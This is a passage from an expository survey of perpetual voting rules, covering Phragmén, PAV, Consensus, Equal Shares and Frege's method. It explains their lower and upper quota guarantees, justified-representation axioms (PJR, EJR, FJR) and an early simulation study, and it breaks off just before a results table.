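Weights that grow faster would help the lone voter here but cause trouble elsewhere. Lackner and Maly's proof uses this conflict. Let G(k) now stand for the weight after k losses:

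1. Suppose one voter wants a and k others want b, over k + 1 rounds. The lone voter must win exactly once. This is possible only if G(k − 1) is at most k · G(1), because otherwise the lone voter would win too often.
2. Suppose instead that two voters want a and k − 1 want b. The two must win twice. By the time of their second win, the others have lost once and have a total weight of (k − 1) · G(1). The two have lost at most k − 1 rounds each, so 2 · G(k − 1) must be at least (k − 1) · G(1).
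3. Now suppose that k voters want a and k others each want an option of their own, over 2k rounds. Before the last of these individuals can win, the other k − 1 must have won, so the supporters of a have lost at least k − 1 rounds. By step 2, their total weight is at least k(k − 1)/2 · G(1). By step 1, the last individual's weight is at most 2k · G(1).

With k = 6, the group has at least 15 · G(1) and the individual at most 12 · G(1), so the individual never wins. The result also applies to the exponential-weights rule of Kozachinskiy and colleagues. That rule limits total losses when voters rarely conflict, but it cannot guarantee a permanent minority its share.

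### The link to seats in parliament

If each voter approves only one option and casts the same ballot in every round, perpetual voting becomes apportionment, the problem of dividing parliamentary seats among parties in proportion to their votes. Each option corresponds to a party, each supporter to a vote, and each round to a seat.

Many parliaments use the D'Hondt method. It gives the next seat to the party with the highest value of

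votes / (seats so far + 1).

If a group of v voters has won w rounds, its option scores v/(w + 1) under Perpetual PAV. Under Perpetual Phragmén, another win would bring each member's load to (w + 1)/v, and the option with the lowest resulting load wins. This is the option with the highest v/(w + 1), so both rules produce the D'Hondt result.

Perpetual Consensus matches a different method, which Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner (2019), in *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege*, derived from a typescript that Frege almost certainly wrote in 1918. Frege wanted to elect one representative per constituency every five years without wasting the votes of minorities. Losing candidates would carry their votes over to the next election, and the winner would do the same after subtracting the average score of all the candidates.

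That average starts low, so early winners have less deducted. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example with ten voters, in which one candidate has five supporters and five others have one each. Frege's own version elects the strongest candidate in eight of the first ten elections. The deduction eventually settles at the number of voters, but in Frege's two worked examples this takes 184 elections, or 920 years. Harrenstein and colleagues therefore fix the deduction at that level from the start. In those ten elections, their version elects the strongest candidate five times and each of the others once. Consensus makes the same fixed deduction, so it chooses the same winners.

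The two methods diverge when proportional shares of the seats are not whole numbers. In T rounds, the proportional share of v out of n voters is Tv/n. A strict standard would give every group at least this number rounded down, its lower quota, and at most this number rounded up, its upper quota. D'Hondt always meets the lower quota but can exceed the upper one, even with only six voters and two rounds. Suppose three voters want a and the other three want b, c and d respectively. Option a wins the first round by 3 to 1 and the second by 1.5 to 1, so half the voters get both decisions when their proportional share is one.

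Harrenstein and colleagues give a larger case with 98 votes and 20 seats:

| Votes | 79 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of 20 seats | 16.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D'Hondt (PAV, Phragmén) | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frege's method (Consensus) | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Frege's method always respects the upper quota but can miss the lower one. In an example with 2,750 voters and 11 rounds, it leaves the second-largest group one decision short:

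| Voters | 1,001 | 1,000 | 206 | 182 | 181 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of 11 rounds | 4.00 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Wins | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four small groups gets a full decision although its share is less than one, so the group of 1,000 gets too few. With fixed shares and m options, where m is at least 4, no group falls more than (m − 3)/2, rounded up, below its lower quota. With two or three options, Frege's method meets both quotas.

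Lackner and Maly prove in their preprint that Perpetual PAV is the only win-based method that always meets the lower quota with fixed ballots. The method with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, for example, fails when four of eight voters want a and the others each want something different. Option a wins the first two rounds, but its supporters then have a total weight of 4/5, so the other four voters, who each have weight 1, win one round each. After six rounds, half the voters have two wins instead of three.

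### Closed groups

Because people rarely face the same options every time, Lackner and Maly extend the two quotas to closed groups. The members of a closed group submit identical ballots in every round and share no approved option with anyone outside it, but the options they approve may change completely between rounds. For example, three colleagues who always approve the same venues, dates and speakers form a closed group as long as nobody else approves any of their choices.

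For every member i of a closed group S, and after every round t, the lower quota for closed groups requires

satₜ(i) ≥ t · |S|/n, rounded down,

and the upper quota for closed groups requires

satₜ(i) ≤ t · |S|/n, rounded up.

Here |S| is the number of people in the group. The requirements apply after every round because an online rule has no information about which round will be the last. For offline rules, Chandak and colleagues also define a weaker lower quota that applies only to the final totals. Six French dinners followed by four Indian ones would satisfy this version, even though the Indian camp would be behind after three dinners.

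Different closed groups never approve the same option, so their fair shares cannot add up to more than the number of rounds. This avoids the conflict that makes individual quotas impossible to guarantee. If everyone belongs to a closed group, each group acts like a party, and the results for parliamentary seats still apply even though the options change. The new difficulty comes from voters outside closed groups, who can disagree in one round and agree in the next.

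### Why every win-based rule fails both quotas

Either quota implies simple proportionality, because all the shares are whole numbers after n rounds. AV, Reset, Equality and every loss-based method fail simple proportionality, so they fail both quotas. Lackner and Maly prove that the win-based methods also fail both, including those that satisfy simple proportionality.

For the upper quota, the two-round example with six voters rules out PAV. To rule out the others, Lackner and Maly make the group larger. Suppose N voters want the same option and N others each want a different one. The group's upper quota after two rounds is 1. It wins the first round, and its total weight is then N · G(1), against 1 for each individual. If G(1) is positive, a large enough N makes the group win again, which exceeds its quota. The definition of a win-based method excludes G(1) = 0, and a method with that value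 would also fail simple proportionality.

The counterexample for the lower quota depends on voters who change sides. With Perpetual PAV and four voters, it looks like this:

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d | a (tie) |
| 2 | a | b | c | d | b (tie) |
| 3 | a | b | c | d | c (tie) |
| 4 | a | a | a | d | a (1.5 to 1) |

Voter 4 is a closed group of one and so should have a win after four rounds. But the other three voters, who have each won once and have a weight of 1/2, combine their weights and win again. Other win-based methods may need more voters for this to happen, but for any positive G(1), enough previous winners can outvote someone who has never won.

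Perpetual Quota fails on the same ballots. In round 4, the first three voters agree, which raises each voter's quota to 1.5 and leaves each with a weight of 0.5, so together they win by 1.5 to 1. It can also exceed the upper quota through a tie. Suppose voter 1 of three always wants a, while the other two want b in odd rounds and both b and c in even rounds. By round 6, all three have at least as many wins as their quota, so every option scores zero. If a wins the tie, voter 1 has won three of six rounds, although a third of the voters should win at most two.

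Perpetual Nash avoids both of Lackner and Maly's counterexamples because it gives such a high weight to voters with no wins, but that weight causes other failures. If seven of ten friends want French food and the other three each want something different, each of the four options wins once in the first four rounds, though French food should have won at least twice. The rule can also give a large group more than its share later on. A closed group of 200 voters facing ten closed groups of 14 wins 21 of the first 34 rounds, when its share is exactly 20.

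### Why Consensus meets the upper quota

Under Perpetual Consensus, all members of a closed group S have the same weight, since they have won and lost the same rounds. Their total weight grows by |S| in every round and falls by n whenever they win. Before the decision in round t, it is therefore

t · |S| − n × (the group's wins so far).

At least one voter always has a positive weight, so an option needs a positive score to win. A closed group can therefore win round t only if it has won fewer than t · |S|/n rounds so far, and one more win brings its total to at most t · |S|/n rounded up. This argument fails for Perpetual Quota because all its weights can be zero at once.

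Consensus does not meet the lower quota, as the case with 2,750 voters shows, but it does protect voter 4 in the four-voter example. The other three voters have each won a round and had the full amount deducted from their weight for it. Their weights are now zero, so voter 4 decides the fourth round alone.

### Paying for decisions from a budget

Perpetual Phragmén meets the lower quota for closed groups. Lackner and Maly prove this through a property called perpetual priceability, which adapts an idea that Peters and Skowron developed for committee elections. Imagine that every voter has the same budget B of virtual money and that each decision costs 1. A sequence of winners has a price system if the voters can pay for it under these conditions:

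- voters pay only for winners they approve;
- the payments for each winner add up to exactly 1;
- nobody spends more than B in total.

With a large enough budget, voters could pay for almost any sequence, including one that satisfies a single voter every time. Perpetual priceability therefore also limits the budget, which starts at zero. In each round, the budget may rise only if no option is affordable, and only by the smallest amount that makes one affordable.

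Phragmén's loads are the payments in this system. Because the rule keeps the highest new load as low as possible, it never raises the budget more than necessary. In the dinner example with three people in the French camp and two in the Indian camp, the budget develops as follows:

| Dinner | Winner | Budget per person | Spent by each French supporter | Spent by each Indian supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
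| 1 | French | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | Indian | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | French | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | French (tie) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Indian | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For committees, the usual condition is that no group with a common candidate may have more than 1 left in its combined budget at the end. Lackner and Maly show that this condition cannot always be met over a series of decisions. Suppose six voters each want a different option in the first round. The winning option's only supporter has to pay its whole price of 1, so everyone's budget must be at least 1. If three of the voters then want a and the other three want b, at least two supporters of the losing option have spent nothing, which leaves that group with at least 2. This happens whichever options win, so the condition has to apply to each increase in the budget instead.

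Priceability implies the lower quota because a neglected group would have money left. Suppose a closed group S has at least one win fewer than its lower quota after T rounds:

1. The T decisions cost T in total, so each of the n voters must have a budget of at least T/n.
2. If the budget is exactly T/n, everyone has spent everything. The group has spent |S| · T/n, and only on options that it approves. Nobody else could contribute to those options, so the group must have won |S| · T/n rounds, which contradicts the shortfall.
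3. If the budget is higher than T/n, the group had more than |S| · T/n to spend. It has spent at most its lower quota minus 1, so it still has more than 1 left.
4. The group could therefore have paid for one of its own options in the round when the budget last rose, even with a slightly smaller increase. The increase was larger than necessary, which priceability forbids.

Priceability conflicts with the upper quota for the same reason. In the six-voter example, three voters want a and the other three want b, c and d respectively. In the first round, a needs a budget of only 1/3 per person, while any other option needs 1, so a must win. In the second, a needs 2/3 and the others still need 1, so a must win again. A priceable rule therefore has to give both decisions to half the voters, which breaks the upper quota. No rule can satisfy both properties for all ballots, so Phragmén, which is priceable,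 fails the upper quota.

Priceability also doesn't determine every choice. Chandak and colleagues describe six voters who all want different things in the first round. In the next three rounds, voters 1 to 3 want g and voters 4 to 6 want h. If voter 1 wins the first round, each voter's budget is already 1, so voters 4 to 6 can pay for h in all three remaining rounds at 1/3 each. The sequence is priceable even though voters 2 and 3 lose all four rounds. Phragmén would choose g at least once, because each win for h raises the loads of its supporters.

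The results for the main rules are as follows:

| Rule | Simple proportionality | Lower quota for closed groups | Upper quota for closed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV, Unit-Cost, Reset, Equality | No | No | No |
| PAV, Nash, Quota, Rotating Dictator | Yes | No | No |
| Phragmén | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consensus | Yes | No | Yes |

Rotating Dictator fails both quotas because its result depends on the order of turns. If the two friends who want Indian food go first, they win the first two dinners, exceeding their upper quota of 1 and leaving the French camp below its lower quota of 1.

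### Choosing between the two guarantees

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* describes Phragmén as the rule that ensures minorities are represented and Consensus as the rule that prevents any group from dominating. This follows from the definitions, but it can mislead readers about which rule is better for small groups. A lower quota protects a group only once its proportional share reaches one whole decision. Until then, a larger group may take far more than its share.

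In a department of 20 people, ten always vote together and the other ten each want something different. Under Phragmén, the bloc wins the first nine decisions. This breaks no lower quota, because each individual is owed a win only after round 20. Under Consensus, the bloc and the individuals alternate for the first ten rounds. If the department makes one decision a month, the difference lasts most of a year, and some members may have left before the individuals start winning.

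Harrenstein and colleagues simulated a million parliamentary elections with five parties and 100 seats, giving each party a random number of votes between 1 and 1,000. The smallest party needed fewer votes per seat than the largest in 11.9% of elections under D'Hondt and 54.5% under Frege's method. With an unbiased method, this would happen about half the time. These results also suggest that limiting large groups helps very small ones more than guaranteeing every group its share rounded down.

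The lower quota is more valuable to a medium-sized group that has already earned several decisions and could lose one to many small groups. If the electorate consists entirely of two or three closed groups, Consensus is safer because it then meets both quotas. With more groups, the choice depends on whether members would object more to a bloc winning more than its share or to a group winning less than its share.

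### Can one rule meet both quotas?

Lackner and Maly left this question open in 2023 and suggested the quota method of Balinski and Young as a starting point. That method works like D'Hondt but skips any party that another seat would put above its upper quota. It satisfies both the lower and upper quotas, and no party loses a seat when the total increases, so it can assign seats one at a time. But it favours large parties nearly as much as D'Hondt does. The smallest party had the advantage in only 12.7% of the simulated elections.

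Since then, no one appears to have published a practical perpetual voting rule that meets both quotas. Chandak and colleagues report that none of their rules meets the upper quota, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* still lists one guarantee each for Phragmén and Consensus.

An artificial rule can keep every closed group within both quotas, though. It groups together voters who cast identical ballots in round 1, then uses the quota method to decide which group's turn it is in each round. That group picks its most popular option. Any closed group must be one of these groups, since its members vote alike from the start and nobody else votes as they do. It wins exactly when its turn comes, so it stays within both quotas.

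Few people would want to use this rule, because it permanently groups voters by their first ballots. If all 20 members of the department approve the same single venue in round 1, they form one group, and every later decision goes to the most popular option, as under AV. The open problem is to find a rule that meets both quotas and still treats voters sensibly when their alliances change.

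## What is owed to groups that agree only some of the time?

Closed groups, whose members vote identically and share no approved option with outsiders, are rare outside textbook examples, and a single unusual ballot can break them up. Suppose one of the three friends who want French food also approves Indian food at one of the ten dinners. Neither camp is then a closed group, so the quotas for closed groups no longer apply to anyone, even though the ballots for the other nine dinners have not changed.

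A looser condition avoids this. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common. They may approve other options too, voters outside the group may approve the same ones, and the members may disagree in the next round. Nobody has to register a group in advance, because the guarantees apply to every possible set of voters.

### Four guarantees

A group's claim depends on its size and on how often it agrees. If a group S agrees in k rounds, then

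claim(S) = k · |S|/n, rounded down.

A group that makes up a share α of the voters and agrees in a share β of the T rounds can therefore claim αβT decisions, rounded down. For example, a quarter of the voters can claim three decisions if they agree in 12 rounds, but only one if they agree in six.

Proportional justified representation (PJR) and extended justified representation (EJR) differ in what it takes to meet the claim:

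- PJR requires at least claim(S) rounds in which at least one member of S approves the winner. It can be a different member each time.
- EJR requires at least one member i of S to have satT(i) ≥ claim(S), so a single person must have all those wins.

Weak PJR and Weak EJR have the same requirements as PJR and EJR, but apply only to groups that agree in every round (k = T). EJR implies PJR, and each implies its weak version. The required wins may come in any round, including rounds in which the group disagrees.

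The names have changed over time, which makes the literature confusing. Bulteau and colleagues introduced both versions of PJR in 2021. Chandak and colleagues added EJR and used one set of names in their 2024 conference paper, then another in the revised version:

| Groups covered | Bulteau and colleagues, 2021 | Conference paper, 2024 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree in every round | all periods intersection PJR | PJR, EJR | Weak PJR, Weak EJR |
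| Agree in some rounds | some periods intersection PJR | Strong PJR, Strong EJR | PJR, EJR |

"EJR" in the 2024 paper is thus what later papers call Weak EJR.

### Why PJR can leave a group badly served

Chandak and colleagues compare PJR and EJR in an example with four voters and eight rounds:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 6 | a, b | a, c | d | d |
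| Rounds 7 and 8 | a, b | a, c | e in both | f in both |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on a in all eight rounds and make up half the electorate, so they can claim four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in six rounds and can claim three. Two sequences of winners give these results:

| Winners | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

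Both sequences satisfy PJR, since each pair has four rounds in which at least one of the two approves the winner. But in the upper sequence, voters 1 and 2 take turns winning with b and c, although both approve a. Each wins two rounds instead of four. EJR rules this out because it requires at least one of them to win four.

EJR's guarantee still covers only one member of each group. A guarantee for every member would sometimes be impossible to meet, as individual quotas are. With one friend who likes both French and Indian food, meeting it would take 12 dinners, but there are only ten.

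The other members also have claims, because they form smaller groups of their own. Suppose six of ten voters agree in all ten rounds. One of them must have at least six wins. The other five still agree with each other, so one of them must have at least five, and so on down to one. Together the six voters have at least 21 wins, an average of 3.5 each, which is a little over half of the six each would get if their common option won six of the ten rounds.

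### Why occasional agreement counts for less

One reason to reduce a group's claim when its members disagree in other rounds is that meeting every group's full claim can be impossible, as Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025) show in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*. In their example, 12 voters make six decisions. Two voters are a sixth of the electorate, so the full claim of any pair that agrees in at least one round would be one decision. In the first round, four voters want x, four want y and four want z. In the other five rounds, all 12 want different things.

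Suppose x wins the first round. The remaining five rounds can satisfy only one voter each, so at least three of the eight supporters of y and z never win. At least two of these three wanted the same option in round 1, so they agreed once and got nothing. The same happens if y or z wins. Under PJR and EJR, such a pair is owed 1 × 2/12, which rounds down to zero.

There is little room for a more generous definition, since Chandak and colleagues prove that even a slight reduction in the group size needed for each decision makes PJR impossible to guarantee. But the definition can leave small groups with no guarantee. For example, two members of a 20-person department who agree in nine decisions out of 18 have a claim of 0.9, which also rounds down to zero.

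### Phragmén: PJR without knowing the future

The more a rule knows about future rounds, the more it can guarantee:

| Rule | What it needs to know | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén | Past and present ballots | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | The same, plus T | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAV, local-search PAV | All ballots in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

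Perpetual Phragmén, which Chandak and colleagues call Sequential Phragmén, satisfies PJR after every round. They prove this by contradiction, supposing that a group of s voters agrees in k rounds and can claim q decisions, but its members approve at most q − 1 winners between them.

1. The group's total load is at most q − 1, since each of those winners adds at most 1 to it.
2. Whenever the group agrees, its common option has a score of at most (1 + q − 1)/s = q/s. The winner's score is no higher.
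3. In at least k − q + 1 of these rounds, no member of the group approves the winner, so the n − s outsiders take on the whole load. None of them can end such a round with more than q/s after taking on load. Together they can take on at most (n − s) · q/s in these rounds.
4. The claim of q decisions means that n/s ≤ k/q, so this total is at most k − q. But the rounds in step 3 add at least k − q + 1, which is a contradiction.

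This result was better than expected, because Bulteau and colleagues had conjectured that no efficient algorithm could find even a Weak PJR outcome. In March 2026, Borodin and Lueger still knew of no other online rule that meets PJR.

Phragmén fails Weak EJR, though. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters whose ballots stay the same for ten rounds. Voters 1 to 3 approve a and b, voters 4 to 7 approve a and c, voters 8 and 9 approve b and c, and voter 10 approves only b. Phragmén alternates between a and b. Voters 4 to 9 all approve c and make up 60% of the electorate, so Weak EJR requires at least one of them to have six wins, but each has five. They fall short by only one win, and at least two of them approved each winner.

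### The Method of Equal Shares: stronger guarantees for steady groups

The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters and Skowron developed for committee elections, gives each voter a budget of 1 at the start. Each decision costs n/T, so the budgets pay for exactly T decisions. This is why the rule has to know the number of rounds. In each round, it does the following:

1. For each option, it finds the lowest cap on individual payments at which the supporters can cover the cost. Supporters with less money than the cap pay whatever they have left.
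2. The option with the lowest cap wins.
3. Its supporters pay, and the next round begins.

For five friends and ten dinners, each dinner costs 0.5. The three who want French food can pay 1/6 each, while the two who want Indian food would have to pay 1/4 each. French food therefore wins the first six dinners, which uses up its supporters' money, and Indian food wins the last four. The totals are proportional, but the supporters of Indian food wait six dinners for their first win. If one of the friends moved away early, the group would have been better off with Phragmén.

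The rule meets Weak EJR because members of a large group can split the price of a decision, so each pays little. If a group can claim q decisions, its members can buy an option they all support for 1/q each. While they can all afford this, the rule never charges any of them more, since it would choose their cheaper option instead. A member with fewer than q wins therefore always has at least 1/q left. If every member had fewer than q wins, the group could still buy a decision, so the rule could not have stopped early. It also could not have decided all T rounds, because that would have used up everyone's money. At least one member must therefore have q or more wins. In the example with ten voters, the rule chooses a seven times and then b three times, so voters 4 to 7 each get seven wins.

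This reasoning fails if the group stops agreeing before it has spent its money. Chandak and colleagues describe 100 voters and ten rounds. In the first seven rounds, 70 voters want a and 30 want b. In the last three, the 70 want c and the other 30 each want something different. Each decision costs 10. The 70 buy the first seven decisions at 1/7 each per round and have nothing left. The 30 still have all their money, but none of them can pay 10 alone, so the rule stops and another method has to decide the last three rounds. Most of the usual methods choose c, which leaves the 30 voters with neither of the two decisions they are owed under PJR.

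When the Method of Equal Shares decides every round without running out of affordable options, its outcome satisfies PJR, but a group cannot count on that in advance. Phragmén's known failure deprives voters of one win, while the failure of Equal Shares shuts out 30% of the voters. Phragmén therefore seems the safer choice for a group whose alliances are likely to change.

### Offline PAV: a guarantee for every agreeing group

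Offline PAV gives a voter with s wins a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s and picks the sequence with the highest total score. In the example with four voters, the sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f scores 6.67 and the sequence d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a scores 8.33.

Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A local search avoids this problem by starting with any sequence and changing the winner of one round at a time, as long as each change raises the score by at least n/T². With five friends and ten dinners, that minimum is 0.05. If the search starts with ten French dinners, changing one to Indian lowers the French camp's score by 3 × 1/10 and raises the Indian camp's by 2 × 1, a net gain of 1.7. The next three changes gain 0.67, 0.29 and 0.07. A fifth would lower the score, so the search stops at six French dinners and four Indian ones. The score cannot exceed n(1 + 1/2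 + … + 1/T), so with these numbers the search always stops within 292 changes.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the local search cannot stop while any group has an unmet claim under EJR. Suppose s voters agree in k rounds and can claim q decisions, but each has fewer than q wins. Consider replacing the winner of each of those k rounds, one at a time, with an option the group agrees on:

1. Each member lost at least k − q + 1 of these rounds and would gain at least 1/q from each replacement. The gains add up to at least s(k − q + 1)/q.
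2. An outsider with u wins loses at most 1/u from each replacement, and at most u of the k replacements affect them. Each outsider therefore loses at most 1, and all of them together at most n − s.
3. The gains exceed the losses by at least n/k, so at least one of the k replacements gains n/k² or more. This is enough for the search to continue.

PAV also avoids a kind of waste that rules with less information cannot always avoid. Suppose five of seven voters want b in all seven rounds. The other two both want a in rounds 1 and 2, then different things from each other. Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares choose b five times, then give the two voters one win each in separate rounds. Choosing a twice and then b five times would have given the two voters two wins each, and the other five would still have had five. But a rule that decides the first two rounds without the later ballots cannot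 take into account that the pair will not agree again.

### Why no rule can guarantee EJR as it goes along

Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, prove that no semi-online rule meets EJR. A case with eight voters and eight rounds shows the difficulty:

1. In the first four rounds, all eight voters want different things, so each round satisfies at most one of them.
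2. A single voter is a group of one that agrees in all eight rounds and can claim 8 × 1/8 = 1 decision. If more than four voters have no win after round 4, they can go on wanting different things, and the last four rounds cannot satisfy them all. The rule must therefore have given four different voters one win each.
3. In the last four rounds, these four winners all want the same option. The other four still want different things, and each needs a win, which takes up all four rounds.
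4. The early winners make up half the electorate and agree in four rounds, so one of them should have at least 4 × 4/8 = 2 wins. Each has one.

If all the ballots are known in advance, the solution is to let the four voters who never unite win the first four rounds and the option that the others share win the last four. Without the later ballots, the rule cannot identify who will unite, even if the number of rounds is known to be eight. PJR doesn't cause this problem here, because the four early winners already have four wins between them.

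This argument does not apply to Weak EJR, since the four winners agree in only half of the rounds. When Borodin and Lueger wrote in March 2026, it was unknown whether an online rule can meet Weak EJR. Finding such a rule would also settle a major open problem about committees: whether a rule can satisfy the committee version of EJR and be committee monotonic, meaning that nobody loses their seat when the committee grows.

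Chandak and colleagues show how to turn the online rule into a committee rule. Every candidate is available in the first round, and each winner drops out of later rounds. The first k winners form the committee of size k, so a larger committee always contains the smaller ones. Suppose a group is large enough to claim q of the k seats and has q candidates in common. If every member approved fewer than q of the k winners, at least one common candidate would still be available, so the group would have agreed in every round. Weak EJR would then guarantee some member at least q approved winners, which is a contradiction. Some member must therefore approve at least q of the winners.

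A proof that no online rule meets Weak EJR would leave the committee problem open. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such a proof may be easier to find than an impossibility proof for committees.

### Checking whether an outcome is fair

A group may want to check the fairness of a sequence of decisions that it reached in some other way. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses one charity a year for a decade and wants its choices to represent its staff, customers and shareholders. Naming a neglected group is an easy way to prove that a sequence is unfair, but showing that no such group exists is much harder. This problem is coNP-complete for PJR, EJR and their weak versions, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works for all ballots.

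The proof for the weak versions relies on the difficulty of finding a large set of people who all know each other. It uses one voter and one round for each person. Each voter approves only b in their own round, both a and b in the rounds of people they know, and only a in all other rounds. A set of voters then agrees in every round exactly when they all know each other, so anyone who could quickly find neglected groups could also quickly find such sets.

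A computer can check all the groups in a 20-person department one by one, but with 50 voters there are about a million billion groups. Elkind and colleagues also identify a case where checking is efficient for any number of voters, which is when options can join the list but never leave it and voters never change their minds about them.

They also describe an integer program that finds the EJR outcome with the highest total satisfaction and can give chosen voters a minimum number of wins. Its running time can grow very quickly with the number of voters. In *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, Teh (2026) shows that maximising satisfaction under these guarantees is NP-complete, even if ballots never change.

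### Groups that nearly agree

EJR counts a round only if everyone in the group approves a common option. Suppose a ten-person department makes 12 decisions. Each time, five members of a group of six support the same option, and the sixth wants something nobody else wants. Each of the six is the odd one out twice. The six never all agree, and the smaller groups among them agree too rarely to claim more than one decision. EJR therefore guarantees the six only one win, even though five of them, half the department, support the same option in every round.

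Three newer guarantees cover such groups better:

| Guarantee | Wins for at least one of the six | Efficient to find? | Efficient to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EJR | 1 | Yes | No |
| EJR+ | 4, with an exception | Yes | Yes |
| FJR | 5 | Yes, through FJR+ | No method known |
| FJR+ | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Phillips and colleagues adapted EJR+ from committee elections. They call a group (σ, τ)-cohesive if, in at least τ rounds, at least σ of its members approve the same option. Those members can differ from round to round. In any round where the whole group agrees, EJR+ requires that either an option they all approve wins or some member has at least στ/n wins overall, rounded down.

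Any five of the department's six members all agree in two rounds, when the sixth is the odd one out. In the other ten rounds, four of the five agree. One of the five must therefore have 4 × 12/10 = 4.8 wins, rounded down to four, unless their common option wins both rounds in which all five agree.

Local-search PAV finds an EJR+ outcome in polynomial time. EJR+ is also easier to check than EJR, although it is more demanding. For each losing option in each round, it is enough to collect all its supporters with fewer than a given number of wins and count how often they agree. Adding voters to a cohesive group keeps it cohesive, so smaller groups need no separate check. A sequence that passes this test also satisfies EJR, so groups can quickly certify many fair outcomes this way, though a sequence that fails may still satisfy EJR.

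Full justified representation (FJR) is based on how many wins a group could guarantee all its members if it controlled its share of the rounds. The group picks a set of rounds and can claim a part of them in proportion to its size, and the guarantee must hold whichever rounds it gets from that set. FJR requires at least one member to actually have that many wins or more. The six colleagues can claim 12 × 6/10 rounds, rounded down to seven. Nobody is the odd one out more than twice, so choosing the majority's option in any seven rounds gives everyone in the group at least five wins. FJR therefore requires at least one of the six to have five or more wins.

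Phillips and colleagues prove that an FJR outcome always exists. Their method forms groups one at a time, always taking the voters with the largest claim, and then assigns rounds, starting with the groups that have the fewest suitable rounds. It must search a huge number of groups, and Phillips and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists.

Teh (2026), in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, answered that question with FJR+, which implies both FJR and EJR+. It uses hₜ(S), the largest number of members of S who approve a single option in round t. Some member of S must have at least β wins if

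h₁(S) + h₂(S) + … + h_T(S) > nβ.

Extra conditions cover some cases in which the two sides are equal. One of these conditions applies to the six colleagues, whose total is 12 × 5 = 60, exactly ten times six. One colleague must therefore have six wins.

To check FJR+, it is enough to count the voters with fewer than β wins, for each value of β, and add up these counts. Finding an FJR+ outcome takes more work, because the usual local search can stop at a sequence that violates FJR. Teh therefore subtracts a small multiple of the least satisfied voter's wins from the PAV score. This ensures that whenever a sequence violates FJR+, changing a single round can improve the score, although penalising the least satisfied voter's wins seems backwards for a fairness rule.

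With 20 voters, ten options and 50 rounds, the formulas give about 35,000 steps for checking an outcome and more than a trillion for finding one. These estimates ignore constant factors, and the search may finish much sooner in practice. Satisfying FJR+ also requires knowing every ballot in advance, because FJR+ implies EJR.

### Ranked ballots

When voters rank the options, Hazon and colleagues treat each voter's top few choices as approved and require proportionality wherever the cutoff falls. Under this requirement, even the weak version of EJR cannot be guaranteed. It already fails when two friends choose two dinners, if one ranks French food first, Thai second and Indian last, while the other ranks Indian first, Thai second and French last.

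If only first choices count, each friend can claim one dinner, so one must be French and the other Indian. If the top two choices count, the friends agree on Thai food at both dinners, and one of them should approve both winners. With one French and one Indian dinner, each friend approves only one winner. This still satisfies PJR, because at least one friend approves the winner at each dinner.

What a rule can guarantee depends on how much the cutoff may vary:

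| Cutoff | Groups that agree in some rounds | Groups that agree in every round |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all voters and rounds | PJR, offline only | PJR, if the rule knows T |
| Can change between rounds | Sometimes impossible to give every group with a claim even one win | PJR, if the rule knows T |
| Can differ for each voter in each round | Sometimes impossible to give every group with a claim even one win | The same |

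Even when each voter has a separate cutoff, taking turns falls short of PJR by only a limited number of rounds. Hazon and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on that limit.

A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same set of options above everything else, though not necessarily in the same order. Three friends who all rank French and Italian food above other cuisines form a solid coalition even if they disagree about which of the two is better. If the same voters form a solid coalition in every round, an online rule can guarantee them a proportional share without knowing how many rounds there will be.

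## How do the rules perform in simulations and with real voters?

A guarantee covers every possible set of ballots, but it gives little idea of what usually happens. A rule that breaks a guarantee might do so often, or only on ballots that nobody would ever cast. To see how the rules behave on more ordinary ballots, researchers have run them on computer-generated votes, real ballots from US elections, and the predictions of models trained on people's moral judgements. One study also asked people which outcomes they wanted.

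### The first simulation

Lackner compared the eight original rules in groups of 20 voters who make 20 decisions. Voters and options are points on a map, and voters prefer the options closest to them. Each run has these steps:

1. Six voters get random positions around the point (−0.5, −0.5) and 14 get random positions around (0.5, 0.5), with a spread of 0.2 in each direction. They keep these positions for all 20 rounds.
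2. In every round, five new options appear at random places in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions.
3. Each voter approves the closest option, and any other option that is at most 1.5 times as far away.
4. The rule picks a winner, and the next round begins.

A voter whose closest option is 0.4 away approves everything within 0.6. If the closest option is 0.1 away, the limit is 0.15, so voters are choosier when they really like an option. They approve 1.8 options on average. Since the options change every round, even close neighbours can vote differently.

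After 10,000 runs, Lackner compared the rules on lower quota compliance, which measures how many voters have their fair share of wins, and on the Gini influence coefficient, which measures how unequal their influence is:

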